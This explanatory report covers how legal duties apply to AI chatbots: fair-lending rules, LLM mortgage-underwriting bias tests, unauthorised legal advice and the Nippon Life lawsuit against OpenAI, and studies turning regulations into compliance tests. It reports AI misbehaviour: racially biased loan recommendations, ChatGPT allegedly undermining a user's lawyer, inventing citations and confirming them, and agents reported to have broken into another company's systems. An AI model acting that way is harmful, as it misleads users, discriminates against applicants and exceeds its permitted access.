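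The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April and effective July 21, states that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact liability. A lender can still violate the amended rule by designing or applying a neutral factor as a proxy for a characteristic such as race, with the intention of helping or harming people on that basis. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that in August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims under federal antidiscrimination law.

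The CFPB argues that ECOA does not cover disparate impact because it lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other antidiscrimination laws. It adds that earlier regulators based the disparate-impact test only on congressional reports. NCLC replies that Congress modelled ECOA on employment law that already recognised disparate impact, and that regulators of both parties read ECOA this way for about 50 years. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and courts do not have to accept the CFPB's interpretation.

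Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the other on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Rouzer was writing for NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs.

Mortgage applicants have separate protection under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured by one. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the act allows disparate-impact claims. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on these claims, but the court's interpretation of the statute still stands.

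State law may apply to other loans too. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws on credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In September, fourteen state attorneys general affirmed in guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

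The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block one of these state rules, New Jersey's. It argues that the rule pushes lenders to make race-conscious choices, which it contends federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This is a serious practical difficulty if a lender can close a racial gap in lending outcomes only by taking race into account, but less serious if the lender can find a neutral scoring method that closes the gap and predicts repayment just as well.

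A lender that makes mortgages or operates in several states therefore still has a legal reason to compare outcomes between groups. A lender that offers only car loans in a state without a disparate-impact rule may currently have no duty to do so, but a large unexplained gap could help a plaintiff argue that the lender discriminated intentionally.

The 2026 rule also changed a part of Regulation B that a filter could check more easily. The regulation prohibits lenders from discouraging people from applying on grounds such as race or religion. The official comments used to cover "acts or practices" as well as statements, so they could apply to a pattern of advertising that avoided certain neighbourhoods. The new version covers only statements, including images, that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a denial or worse terms on one of those grounds. A guard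 model could flag "We don't lend to people from your country", but not a campaign that showed attractive offers only to white customers. The amended rule generally does not treat such offers as discouraging the people they were not meant for.

### Testing a language model as an underwriter

Before a lender uses a model, an auditor can test it for some kinds of discrimination by giving it pairs of applications that differ in one characteristic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) did this with 6,000 versions of 1,000 real mortgage applications, varying only race and credit score. They asked language models whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge.

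The models recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. In the main experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. At a score of 640, the model recommended approving 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of Black applicants, a Black-to-white approval ratio below 0.84.

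Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. The models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would behave. The applications also stated the applicant's race, which lenders would normally leave out of credit decisions. A model might still infer race from a name, an address or a former school, and an auditor could vary those details in the same way.

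This type of test measures whether the model treats two otherwise identical people differently. It would not detect the gap caused by a credit history rule that applies equally to everyone. Under such a rule, changing an applicant's race would not change the decision, but approval rates could still be 80% and 56% because the groups have different credit histories. To find both problems, a lender would have to test matched applications before launch and compare actual approval rates afterwards. The lender would also need to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the prompt, since a single instruction made such a difference in the experiment.

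## Legal advice and the unauthorised practice of law

US states let only licensed lawyers practise law for other people. A chatbot that tells someone how to answer a lawsuit may therefore break the law against unauthorised practice, even if everything it writes is correct.

People may represent themselves in court, and many who do now use AI. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. The share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release, although such software makes mistakes.

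### Why states license lawyers

In the early nineteenth century, many states let almost anyone argue a case, but Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, reasoning that the licensing law protected people from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917 the state also barred corporations from supplying legal services. By then, as Kalish recounts, companies were competing with lawyers for work on contracts and other paperwork, so the rules protected lawyers' business as well as their clients.

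The modern case for licensing rests on four things that a client can expect from a lawyer:

- **Loyalty.** A lawyer may not represent a landlord and a tenant against each other. A chatbot may be helping both on the same afternoon.
- **Confidentiality.** Lawyers must keep clients' secrets, and courts generally can't make them reveal what a client told them. Someone who pastes a lawyer's letter into a chatbot may lose that protection.
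- **Competence.** Lawyers have to pass an examination and keep their knowledge current.
- **Discipline.** A court can suspend or disbar a lawyer, and a client can sue for malpractice.

ChatGPT has passed a bar examination, so competence may be the easiest of the four for software to match. An output filter could help further by catching legal errors, but it could do little about the other three, which depend on the adviser's relationship with the client and the courts.

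### Legal information and legal advice

Most states let anyone publish legal information, which describes the law in general. Legal advice applies the law to a particular person's facts. States define the practice of law differently, however, and the differences matter for a chatbot:

| Place | What counts as practising law | Consequence for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Preparing court papers and legal documents, and "all advice to clients" on legal matters | Drafting is covered, but a user may not be a "client" |
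| Washington State | Applying legal principles and judgment to another person's circumstances | A personalised answer is close to the core of the definition |
| District of Columbia | Giving legal advice or services in a client relationship of trust or reliance | Much depends on how the user regards the service |
| Texas | Services that need legal skill, except software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer | A notice may take the product outside the definition |
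| New York | The statute gives no full definition, and courts look for advice to a particular person | General guides are allowed |

New York's courts tested the last of these in the 1960s, when the county lawyers' association tried to stop the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of instructions and blank forms. The state's highest court allowed the book in 1967. Its author offered the same text to every reader and had no relationship with any of them. As with the exclusion for investment publications, a chatbot no longer resembles the book once it collects details of a user's family and property and writes the will.

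### One tenancy question and three answers

Suppose Sam moved out of a New York apartment 20 days ago. The landlord has kept the $1,800 deposit and sent no explanation. Sam describes this to a chatbot and asks what to do. The chatbot might give any of these answers:

1. "In New York, a landlord must usually return the deposit within 14 days of the tenant moving out, with an itemised statement of any deductions. A landlord who misses the deadline generally loses the right to keep any of it."
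2. "Your landlord missed the deadline, so you are entitled to the full $1,800. Send a written demand, and if that fails, sue in small claims court."
3. A completed claim against the landlord for $1,800, plus $3,600 in punitive damages for a wilful violation, ready for Sam to sign.

The first answer is information. The second applies the law to Sam's facts, which makes it advice under the usual test. The third is a document that affects legal rights, and Illinois would count preparing one for a client as practising law.

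The most obvious way for a filter to separate the first answer from the second is to block replies that tell users what they are entitled to or what they should file. But the chatbot could instead write, "A tenant who has waited 20 days without a statement is generally entitled to the whole deposit," which gives Sam the same conclusion without mentioning Sam. The filter would need to compare the reply with the question to recognise that the hypothetical tenant is Sam. Even the first answer leaves Sam only one step away from that conclusion.

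Drawing the line between the second answer and the third is technically easier because a completed court document has names, amounts and a standard layout. A filter could allow blank forms and block completed ones, but this would let through most of the advice and stop Sam from getting help with the clerical part of the task. Many courts offer programs that fill in forms from users' answers.

The filter would also need information about who is asking. If a tenants' lawyer asked for the third answer, reviewed the draft and filed it for Sam, the same text would be part of a licensed lawyer's practice. Whether anyone breaks the law when Sam uses it depends on the state, the company's role and whether a lawyer is involved. The rule on legal advice is therefore a context duty backed by an accountability duty.

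A lawyer might also improve the answer by asking about what Sam left out. The 14-day rule doesn't cover every kind of tenancy. Sam may have left the apartment but kept the keys, in which case the landlord could dispute the date. Sam may also owe two months' rent, in which case suing could provoke a counterclaim. A filter could require the chatbot to ask such questions before it answers, which would probably help Sam more than a disclaimer would.

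### OpenAI's policy and the MLCommons benchmark

Two widely known content policies try to cover legal, medical and financial advice with a single rule. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI updated its usage policies to prohibit using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, "such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" (quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*).

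Some news reports and social media posts interpreted this as a ban on ChatGPT giving such advice. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health work, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand legal and health information. OpenAI's earlier rules for developers building on its models had required a qualified professional to review tailored legal advice.

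The policy is therefore a term of use that binds the customer, and OpenAI did not present it as a new filter on what the model writes. The rule would also be difficult to automate. A filter could often determine from the conversation whether a reply is tailored. But it would also have to determine whether the advice requires a licence, which varies by state, and whether a professional is appropriately involved, which the conversation may not show.

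By contrast, AILuminate, a general-purpose safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, accepts "specialized advice" if it comes with a disclaimer, as Gehrmann and colleagues note. This rule is a requirement on the output, so a guard model can check it using only the question and the reply.

The two policies give nearly opposite results for Sam's question. The second answer would pass the MLCommons benchmark if it ended with a suitable disclaimer, but OpenAI's policy would prohibit it without a lawyer's involvement. If a legal aid lawyer had approved the answer and left out the disclaimer, OpenAI's policy would allow it, but the benchmark might count it as a violation. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that a disclaimer may be a sensible minimum for providers of general-purpose models. Passing the benchmark would be weak evidence of a law firm's compliance.

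### What a disclaimer can do

Texas gives disclaimers the clearest legal effect. In 1999 a federal judge barred Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms, from sale in the state. The legislature responded that year by excluding software and similar products from the practice of law if they "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A filter could ensure that this disclaimer appears. It is less clear whether the exclusion protects a chatbot that discusses one person's case for weeks, because lawmakers wrote it for the books, forms and programs of the 1990s.

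Elsewhere, a disclaimer mostly serves as evidence. In the District of Columbia, it might help show that the user had no reason to trust the software as a client trusts a lawyer, though the disclaimer would be less convincing if the software then told the user to fire her lawyer. Under Washington State's test, a disclaimer doesn't change whether a chatbot has applied legal principles to someone's circumstances.

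A disclaimer may also protect a company against its own users, who accept its terms. OpenAI makes this argument in the Illinois lawsuit described below, noting that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). But the plaintiff is the user's opponent in court, and it never agreed to those terms for the conversations at issue.

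Small print would not necessarily cure a misleading advertisement either. DoNotPay, a subscription service for consumers, promoted itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, accused it of deception. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched the work of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to assess the output's quality. The final order, issued in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also prohibited the company from advertising, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

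The FTC's case against DoNotPay was about advertising, so the agency did not have to show that the company had practised law. A filter could find the words "robot lawyer" in an advertisement or a reply, but someone would have to examine the company's test results to decide whether it may make a more modest comparison with a lawyer.

### Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI

On March 4, 2026, the American insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over help that ChatGPT had allegedly given a former claimant. According to the complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits in January 2024, taking a payment and giving up any further claims. The court dismissed her case permanently. A year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she could not.

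Dela Torre gave her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers, used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, and filed it in January 2025. She then filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the same case, several of them before the judge had ruled on the first motion. The judge denied the first motion in February because second thoughts were not a valid reason to reopen the case. Nippon Life also lists 44 motions and similar papers from a second lawsuit.

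The insurer claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her misuse the courts, and practised law without a licence. It wants a declaration that OpenAI broke the Illinois licensing law, $300,000 in compensation, and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. The insurer also wants a permanent injunction against ChatGPT giving legal advice to individuals, which would probably require a far broader filter than one aimed at frivolous lawsuits.

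In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with the help of a tool. It said the judges in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while describing it as a program that predicts words. The two positions are less contradictory than Kalish suggests, since a self-help book has no intentions either and can also improve access to justice. But OpenAI would have difficulty relying on that comparison, because ChatGPT assessed the lawyer's letter for Dela Torre, which a book could not have done.

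Nippon Life responds that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, and that OpenAI showed this intent in how it trained the model. Nippon Life has also pointed the court to a report by OpenAI on AI agents that broke into another company's systems, in which OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI counters that persistence is not the same as desiring an outcome.

Nippon Life's complaint describes OpenAI's automated safety systems, usage logs and human reviewers, and Kalish reports that the insurer relies on this monitoring to argue that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations. A court may not accept that scanning a conversation amounts to knowing its contents. If it did, more careful monitoring could make it harder for a company that runs a filter to deny knowing about what it failed to stop.

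The complaint also cites the October 2025 policy and contends that ChatGPT's earlier terms did not prohibit users from seeking legal advice. Dela Torre began asking ChatGPT for legal advice in January 2025. The change might suggest that OpenAI could have acted sooner, though prohibiting users from seeking such advice would not by itself have changed the replies she received.

A filter would have had trouble picking out the harmful replies. Dela Torre's first motion used Rule 60(b), the federal court procedure for asking a judge to reopen a closed case. A guard model with access to the whole conversation could have detected the signed release and displayed a warning that the motion would probably fail and might breach the settlement. Blocking the motion would have meant judging its merits before the court did. The later filings would be easier to catch in one respect, because the problem was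 partly their number. A limit on repeated filings in a dismissed case would be an aggregate rule, so the software would need to track the case across many conversations.

The case was still pending in October. The unlicensed-practice claim relies on the older of Illinois's two statutes, which lawmakers wrote for individuals. Kalish considers the 1917 law on corporations a more obvious fit, but the insurer did not invoke it. The judge may also decide the case without settling what counts as practising law by machine because, as the National Law Review observes, the claim about misuse of the courts does not depend on that question.

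Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as a problem of product design, in which accuracy and disclaimers matter less than what a company built the system to do. The FDA takes a similar approach to medical software. Under the paper's approach, evidence such as the developer's instructions to the model would matter more than a sample of its replies.

### New York's bill on chatbots and the professions

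New York lawmakers have proposed two versions of a rule covering law, medicine, engineering and several other professions. The original bill, S7263 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025), would have prohibited companies from letting a chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Anyone harmed could have sued for damages, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful.

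The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, presented it as a response to chatbots that falsely claim to hold licences (Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*). Critics said it went much further. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and professional practice began. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* noted that the word "substantive" was open to interpretation and predicted that companies might heavily filter their legal and health chatbots or withdraw them.

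The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI supported the proposal, but its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) warned that covering so many professions at once could create uncertainty and discourage legitimate uses. The committee recommended starting with the professions where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake.

The Senate amended the bill on May 26, 2026, and the new version is much closer to something a filter could enforce:

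| | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot may not do | Give a substantive response that would be unlicensed practice | Impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be unlawful for a person |
| The company's state of mind | No knowledge required | Must "knowingly permit" it |
| Who can sue | Anyone harmed | The attorney general |
| Money | Actual damages, plus costs if wilful | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
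| Telling users it is a chatbot | Required, but no defence | Required, but no defence |

Under the original text, the second answer to Sam could have been a violation because it gives legal advice. Under the amended text, the company would have a strong argument that the same answer is lawful as long as the chatbot does not pose as a lawyer. Most of the rule would then be an output duty, like the bans on falsely claiming to hold a health licence.

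The amendment would also give a filter some direct legal value, because a company would not be liable if the impersonation resulted from a user intentionally getting around its terms of service or safeguards. To rely on this exception, the company would need a safeguard, or at least a term that prohibits the conduct. A court would still have to decide what the user intended, since someone who types "pretend you're my lawyer" may be trying to defeat a filter or may just want the reply in plain language.

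Both versions require a notice at least as large as any other text on the website. The bar association's committee had called this unworkable and suggested deleting the requirement. A filter that reads text can find the notice but cannot measure its size on the screen.

Neither version is law. The Senate sent the amended bill to its Rules Committee on June 5, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* lists no further action. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports that lawmakers adjourned in the first week of June and doesn't list the bill among the AI measures that passed. The two-year session ends at the end of 2026, so the sponsors would normally have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

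### What lawyers must do when they use these tools

A licensed lawyer may use AI to draft advice or a court filing, but remains responsible for it. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, explained how its model rules apply in *Formal Opinion 512*, issued in July 2024. The opinion is not binding, though most states base their own rules on the ABA's. The main duties can be sorted as follows:

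| Duty | Kind of duty | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Make no false statement of law or fact to a court | Output and context | Look up cases and quotations |
| Understand the tool and verify its work as far as the task requires | Process | Record what the lawyer opened and checked |
| Protect clients' information, and get informed consent before entering it into tools that learn from what users type | Context and process | Detect clients' names in a prompt |
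| Tell clients about the use of AI when it matters to their decisions | Context | Remind the lawyer |
| Charge reasonable fees, and bill by the hour only for time actually spent | Process | Compare bills with activity logs |
| Supervise other lawyers and staff | Accountability | Hold a draft until someone approves it |

Invented cases are the best-known failure. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with fictitious cases from ChatGPT and then stood by them. An Illinois appeals court later sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs included false citations and quotations (Law360, *Ill. Atty Sanctioned For AI Slop In Starbucks Bias Suit*). A Florida judge called a company's motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst" (Law360, *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse*).

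Software can catch many of these errors. One of Dela Torre's filings cites *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, 944 F.Supp.2d 602, as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina. The citation refers to page 602 of volume 944 in a printed series of federal decisions. A checker can look up that page and find that it belongs to *Barrows v. City of Chattanooga*, a Tennessee case that begins on page 596. The checker then flags the citation because the title and court don't match.

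A checker that searched only for the title could accept the false citation, because the Illinois Supreme Court decided a real case called *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* in 2011, which also concerned an arbitration clause. Asking the chatbot to verify a citation is worse. According to Nippon Life, ChatGPT confirmed the citation and summarised the supposed decision when someone asked it about the South Carolina case. One of the lawyers in *Mata* had also asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and was wrongly told that it was.

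Other mistakes take more than a lookup to detect. If a brief quotes a real case, software can search the decision for the quotation. If the brief describes what the case decided, a guard model can compare the description with the decision, but it may miss that the quoted passage comes from a dissenting judge or that the facts were different. A citator, a database that tracks how later courts treated each case, can show that a higher court has overturned the decision.

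Omissions are harder to detect. Under the ABA's model rules, a lawyer must tell the court about a directly adverse decision from a controlling court if the other side has not mentioned it. A brief could leave out such a decision even if every citation in it is genuine and accurate. A research tool could suggest candidates, but the lawyer would have to judge whether any are directly adverse.

The checker can also raise false alarms. If its database lacks 5% of genuine decisions, perhaps because they are recent or unpublished, a brief with 40 real citations would produce about two flags. Someone would then need to find those decisions elsewhere. A lawyer who gets used to such flags might dismiss the one that points to an invented case.

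Whoever signs a filing in federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. A checker's clean report may be part of that inquiry, but the judge can still sanction the signer if an argument is baseless.

Some courts regulate how lawyers use AI as well as what they file. In December 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reported that a judge had caught an attorney using a chatbot to answer her questions during a hearing. The judge barred lawyers from using AI to compose real-time answers in her court. The ban applies even if the chatbot's answer is correct, so no filter on the text could enforce it.

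### Access to justice and freedom of speech

The strongest objection to blocking legal advice is that many people have no other source of it. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received too little help or none with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Someone in Sam's position might spend more on a lawyer than the $1,800 deposit they want to recover. If a rule limited chatbots to the first answer, its main effect would be to keep Sam from the simple and correct conclusion that the landlord is late.

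Supporters of licensing can point to Dela Torre. If the complaint is accurate, her lawyer had given her correct advice, and the chatbot persuaded her to abandon it. The insurer had to pay lawyers to answer dozens of filings, and the courts had to process them. A bad lawyer can also file hopeless motions, but a judge can discipline the lawyer, and the client can seek compensation. This supports holding someone accountable for harmful advice better than it supports banning all legal advice from chatbots, since Sam's second answer poses much less risk than a strategy for reopening a settled case.

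A filter could reflect that difference by allowing personalised answers about small sums and simple deadlines, requiring a warning when the user mentions a signed settlement, and referring anyone facing eviction or a criminal charge to legal aid. This policy would be defensible as a way to reduce harm, but a state that prohibits personalised advice would not have to accept it.

Licensing laws also restrict speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. It also confirmed that states may regulate professional conduct even when doing so incidentally affects speech. These two principles conflict when states regulate legal advice, because it consists almost entirely of words.

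Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, relied on the First Amendment to defend its plan to train volunteers who were not lawyers. The volunteers would have given people free advice on answering debt collection lawsuits by filling in a short court form. In 2022, a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing its licensing rules against them. In September 2025, an appeals court set that order aside and sent the case back, holding that the rules did not target particular messages and that the judge had applied too strict a test. Under the more lenient test, the state still has to show that its restriction serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

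A chatbot company would also face a dispute over whether software's output is protected speech. In a 2025 case about Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at an early stage that it was. The company could also argue that users have a right to receive information, which does not require the chatbot to have rights. That argument seems strongest for general explanations of the law and weaker for a completed court filing, where the state can more easily say it is regulating a service.

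## How much of a rulebook can bind a single response

Most duties in medical and financial laws fall on people and firms, and only some concern what a chatbot writes. Rhodes and Singer published figures on that share. Before testing any model with BMMS, they extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 public documents and kept only those that an assistant could obey or break in a single response or tool call (an instruction that makes other software act).

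This criterion is looser than the definition of an output duty. A broker's duty to recommend only what is in the customer's best interest seems to meet it, because one reply can break that duty, but a filter would need the customer's file to detect the breach. The share of the rulebook that meets the criterion is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate of what a filter could check from one text.

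### Three models vote on 1,003 obligations

Three language models from three companies answered a questionnaire about the act that each obligation governs. An obligation stayed in if at least two of them judged that it could bind an assistant, and 489 did (48.8%). The rate varied widely with the type of document:

| Type of document | Documents | Obligations | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' own specifications | OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's Constitution | 572 | 68.0% |
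| AI-transparency statutes | Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the Colorado AI Act, California's SB 1001 | 62 | 32.3% |
| Conduct regulation | FINRA's 2026 guidance, Articles 24–25 of MiFID II (the EU's main law on investment services), Regulation Best Interest | 181 | 25.4% |
| Analytical guidance | Two reports from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own | 163 | 16.0% |

The other 25 obligations come from a financial industry group's policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, for which the study reports no rate.

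The overall figure of 48.8% is a poor guide to law, because more than half of the obligations come from the two AI companies. The panel kept just under a quarter of the obligations in the other nine documents. A stricter vote would also have lowered the total. All three models agreed on only 309 obligations, and 231 remained after Rhodes and Singer removed those with low confidence or a mixture of duties.

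Rhodes and Singer conclude that an organisation looking for rules to test an assistant against will find more of them in its vendor's specification than in regulation. This is unsurprising, since vendors write specifications to describe how an assistant should behave. The finding is of limited use to a compliance officer, because a brokerage whose chatbot followed the Model Spec perfectly would still owe its customers every duty in Regulation Best Interest, including those the panel set aside. Like the counts of HIPAA clauses, these percentages also do not reflect how often each rule applies.

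### A human check of 60 obligations

One expert judged 60 of the obligations, half of them kept and half rejected, without knowing how the panel had voted.

| Type of document | Kept by the panel: expert agreed | Rejected by the panel: expert would have kept |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' specifications | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 10 of 18 |
| Conduct regulation | 4 of 6 (66.7%) | 0 of 2 |
| Analytical guidance | 2 of 4 (50.0%) | 0 of 6 |
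| Transparency statutes and acceptable-use policy | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |

The panel kept too little from the specifications, which often describe the assistant's behaviour without phrasing it as a rule, and too much from the regulatory documents. These results can be used to correct the original rates. If y is the share that the panel kept, p the precision (the share of kept items that the expert agreed with) and d the share of rejected items that the expert would have kept, then

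corrected share = yp + (1 − y)d

Rhodes and Singer report corrected shares of 82.0% for the specifications and 8.0% for analytical guidance. They give none for conduct regulation, but applying the formula to their data gives

0.254 × 0.667 + 0.746 × 0 ≈ 17%

or about one obligation in six. This number is very uncertain because it depends on eight judgments by one person. The 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from 30% to 90%, which alone would put the corrected share anywhere between 8% and 23%. The zero in the formula comes from just two rejected items. If the panel had wrongly rejected one conduct obligation in ten, the corrected share would be about 24%, almost the same as before the correction.

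The gap between company specifications and financial regulation is better supported than any of these percentages. It would still be roughly twofold if the panel's wrongful rejection rate for regulation and guidance were 32%, the top of its confidence interval. The rate for transparency statutes has the weakest support, because the expert disagreed with both kept items from the group that includes those statutes.

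### Article 50 and the duty to design a system that discloses

Before the count, Rhodes and Singer recorded predictions for three of the laws. The results for MiFID II and the Colorado AI Act fell within their predicted ranges. For Article 50 of the EU AI Act, they expected the panel to keep 60% to 90% of the obligations, but it kept 39.3%.

Article 50 is largely about telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output, so the prediction was reasonable. But according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the provider's duty is to design a system that informs them, and a single reply often can't show whether the provider has done so.

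Suppose a bank's chatbot writes, "Your new card will arrive on Tuesday," without mentioning that it is an AI. The bank has probably done enough if a banner above the chat window told the customer this before the conversation began. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to suffice in most cases. They let providers choose the method, but a notice only in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague label such as "assistant".

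A filter could add "You are talking to an AI system" to the first reply, since the guidelines allow a chatbot to give the notice in its greeting. It could not check whether a blind customer's screen reader announces a banner, or whether a child would understand the banner. Adding the notice to every reply would be a crude alternative, and the European Commission warns that people stop noticing constant disclosures.

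Some of the duty is easier to check from the conversation. Under the guidelines, a system should disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it, so a guard model could block a reply such as "Yes, I'm a real person." The guidelines also list periodic reminders as likely to be necessary where users are more easily misled, such as in financial advice, insurance, legal assistance and health advice. Software can insert those reminders, but the provider has to decide how often.

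Whether the rule applies can depend on how the text reaches the customer. If a bank employee properly reviews the sentence about the card and sends it, the customer is not interacting directly with AI, so this duty does not apply.

Another paragraph of Article 50 requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The requirement does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a spell-check does not count as review. A hospital's unlabelled article about vaccines might therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on whether a person reviewed it before publication.

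Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that tests its compliance only by checking replies would miss much of what an inspector might ask about.

### Qualifiers lost in extraction

All these counts depend on software that turns legal prose into a list of separate rules. In the BMMS check, the expert judged 53 of 56 extracted rules (94.6%) faithful to the original wording. But some of the rules marked faithful had lost a qualifying clause, according to the expert's notes. One prohibition was missing its exception for cases where obeying it would enable a more severe harm.

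Losing a qualifier from a rule can raise or lower the number of violations measured. Rhodes and Singer infer that it can only inflate the number, because a model that correctly relies on a missing exception will fail the test. This is true of a ban that loses an exception. For example, a filter that enforced FINRA's ban on predictions without its exceptions would block lawful price targets in research reports. But when a permission loses a condition, the filter misses violations. A filter that kept HIPAA's permission to report domestic violence but lost the duty to tell the victim would pass reports made without the victim's knowledge.

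Other projects have had similar problems. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes earlier research in which obligations were often embedded in conditions and exceptions that simple pattern matching could not handle. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) extracted obligations from rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and checked 66 of them from a fuel standard. Three were wrong because the software had treated "EPA may publish", which gives the agency a choice, as a duty on the companies it regulates.

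Extraction can also miss obligations. *Who Gets Heeded?* found 569 obligations in one proposed EPA rule on its first search and another 278 on a second pass, typically in passive sentences or inside definitions. A percentage such as the 25.4% for conduct regulation therefore depends on how thoroughly the software searched and how finely it divided the text, as well as on the law.

### Scores that change with the judge

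Rhodes and Singer tested models on 397 of the 489 obligations. They left out 88, nearly all from the company specifications, because testing them would have meant asking for content that AI providers prohibit. Four more also went untested. They used four prompts for each remaining obligation: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into violating it.

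A language model judged each response as compliant (0), marginal (0.5) or a violation (1). If vᵢ is a model's average on rule i and wᵢ is the rule's weight, then

compliance score = 1 − Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ

Rules that use words such as "must" have a weight of 5, and those that use "should" have a weight of 1.5. The score excludes prompts that the model declined to engage with. A model could therefore raise its score by avoiding difficult questions, although this made little difference to the comparisons in the study.

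On the 46 conduct rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 and GPT-4o scored 0.49. Both models are now old, and the scores also depend on the judge. When two other language models judged a sample of the same responses, one raised the average score by 0.037 and the other lowered it by 0.098. The score of one small model, Gemma 2 9B, varied by 0.216 across the three judges.

The ranking of the models barely changed. A bank could therefore use this kind of test to choose between two models, but it would have a weak basis for telling a regulator that its chatbot had passed a threshold of 0.75, because a model that scored 0.80 with one judge might score 0.70 with another.

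### Three other translations of policy into tests

Other researchers have started from different documents and discarded different material. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents software that converts policy documents into structured rules. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100,000 generated examples for testing guard models in eight fields. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots follow a company's lists of permitted and forbidden topics.

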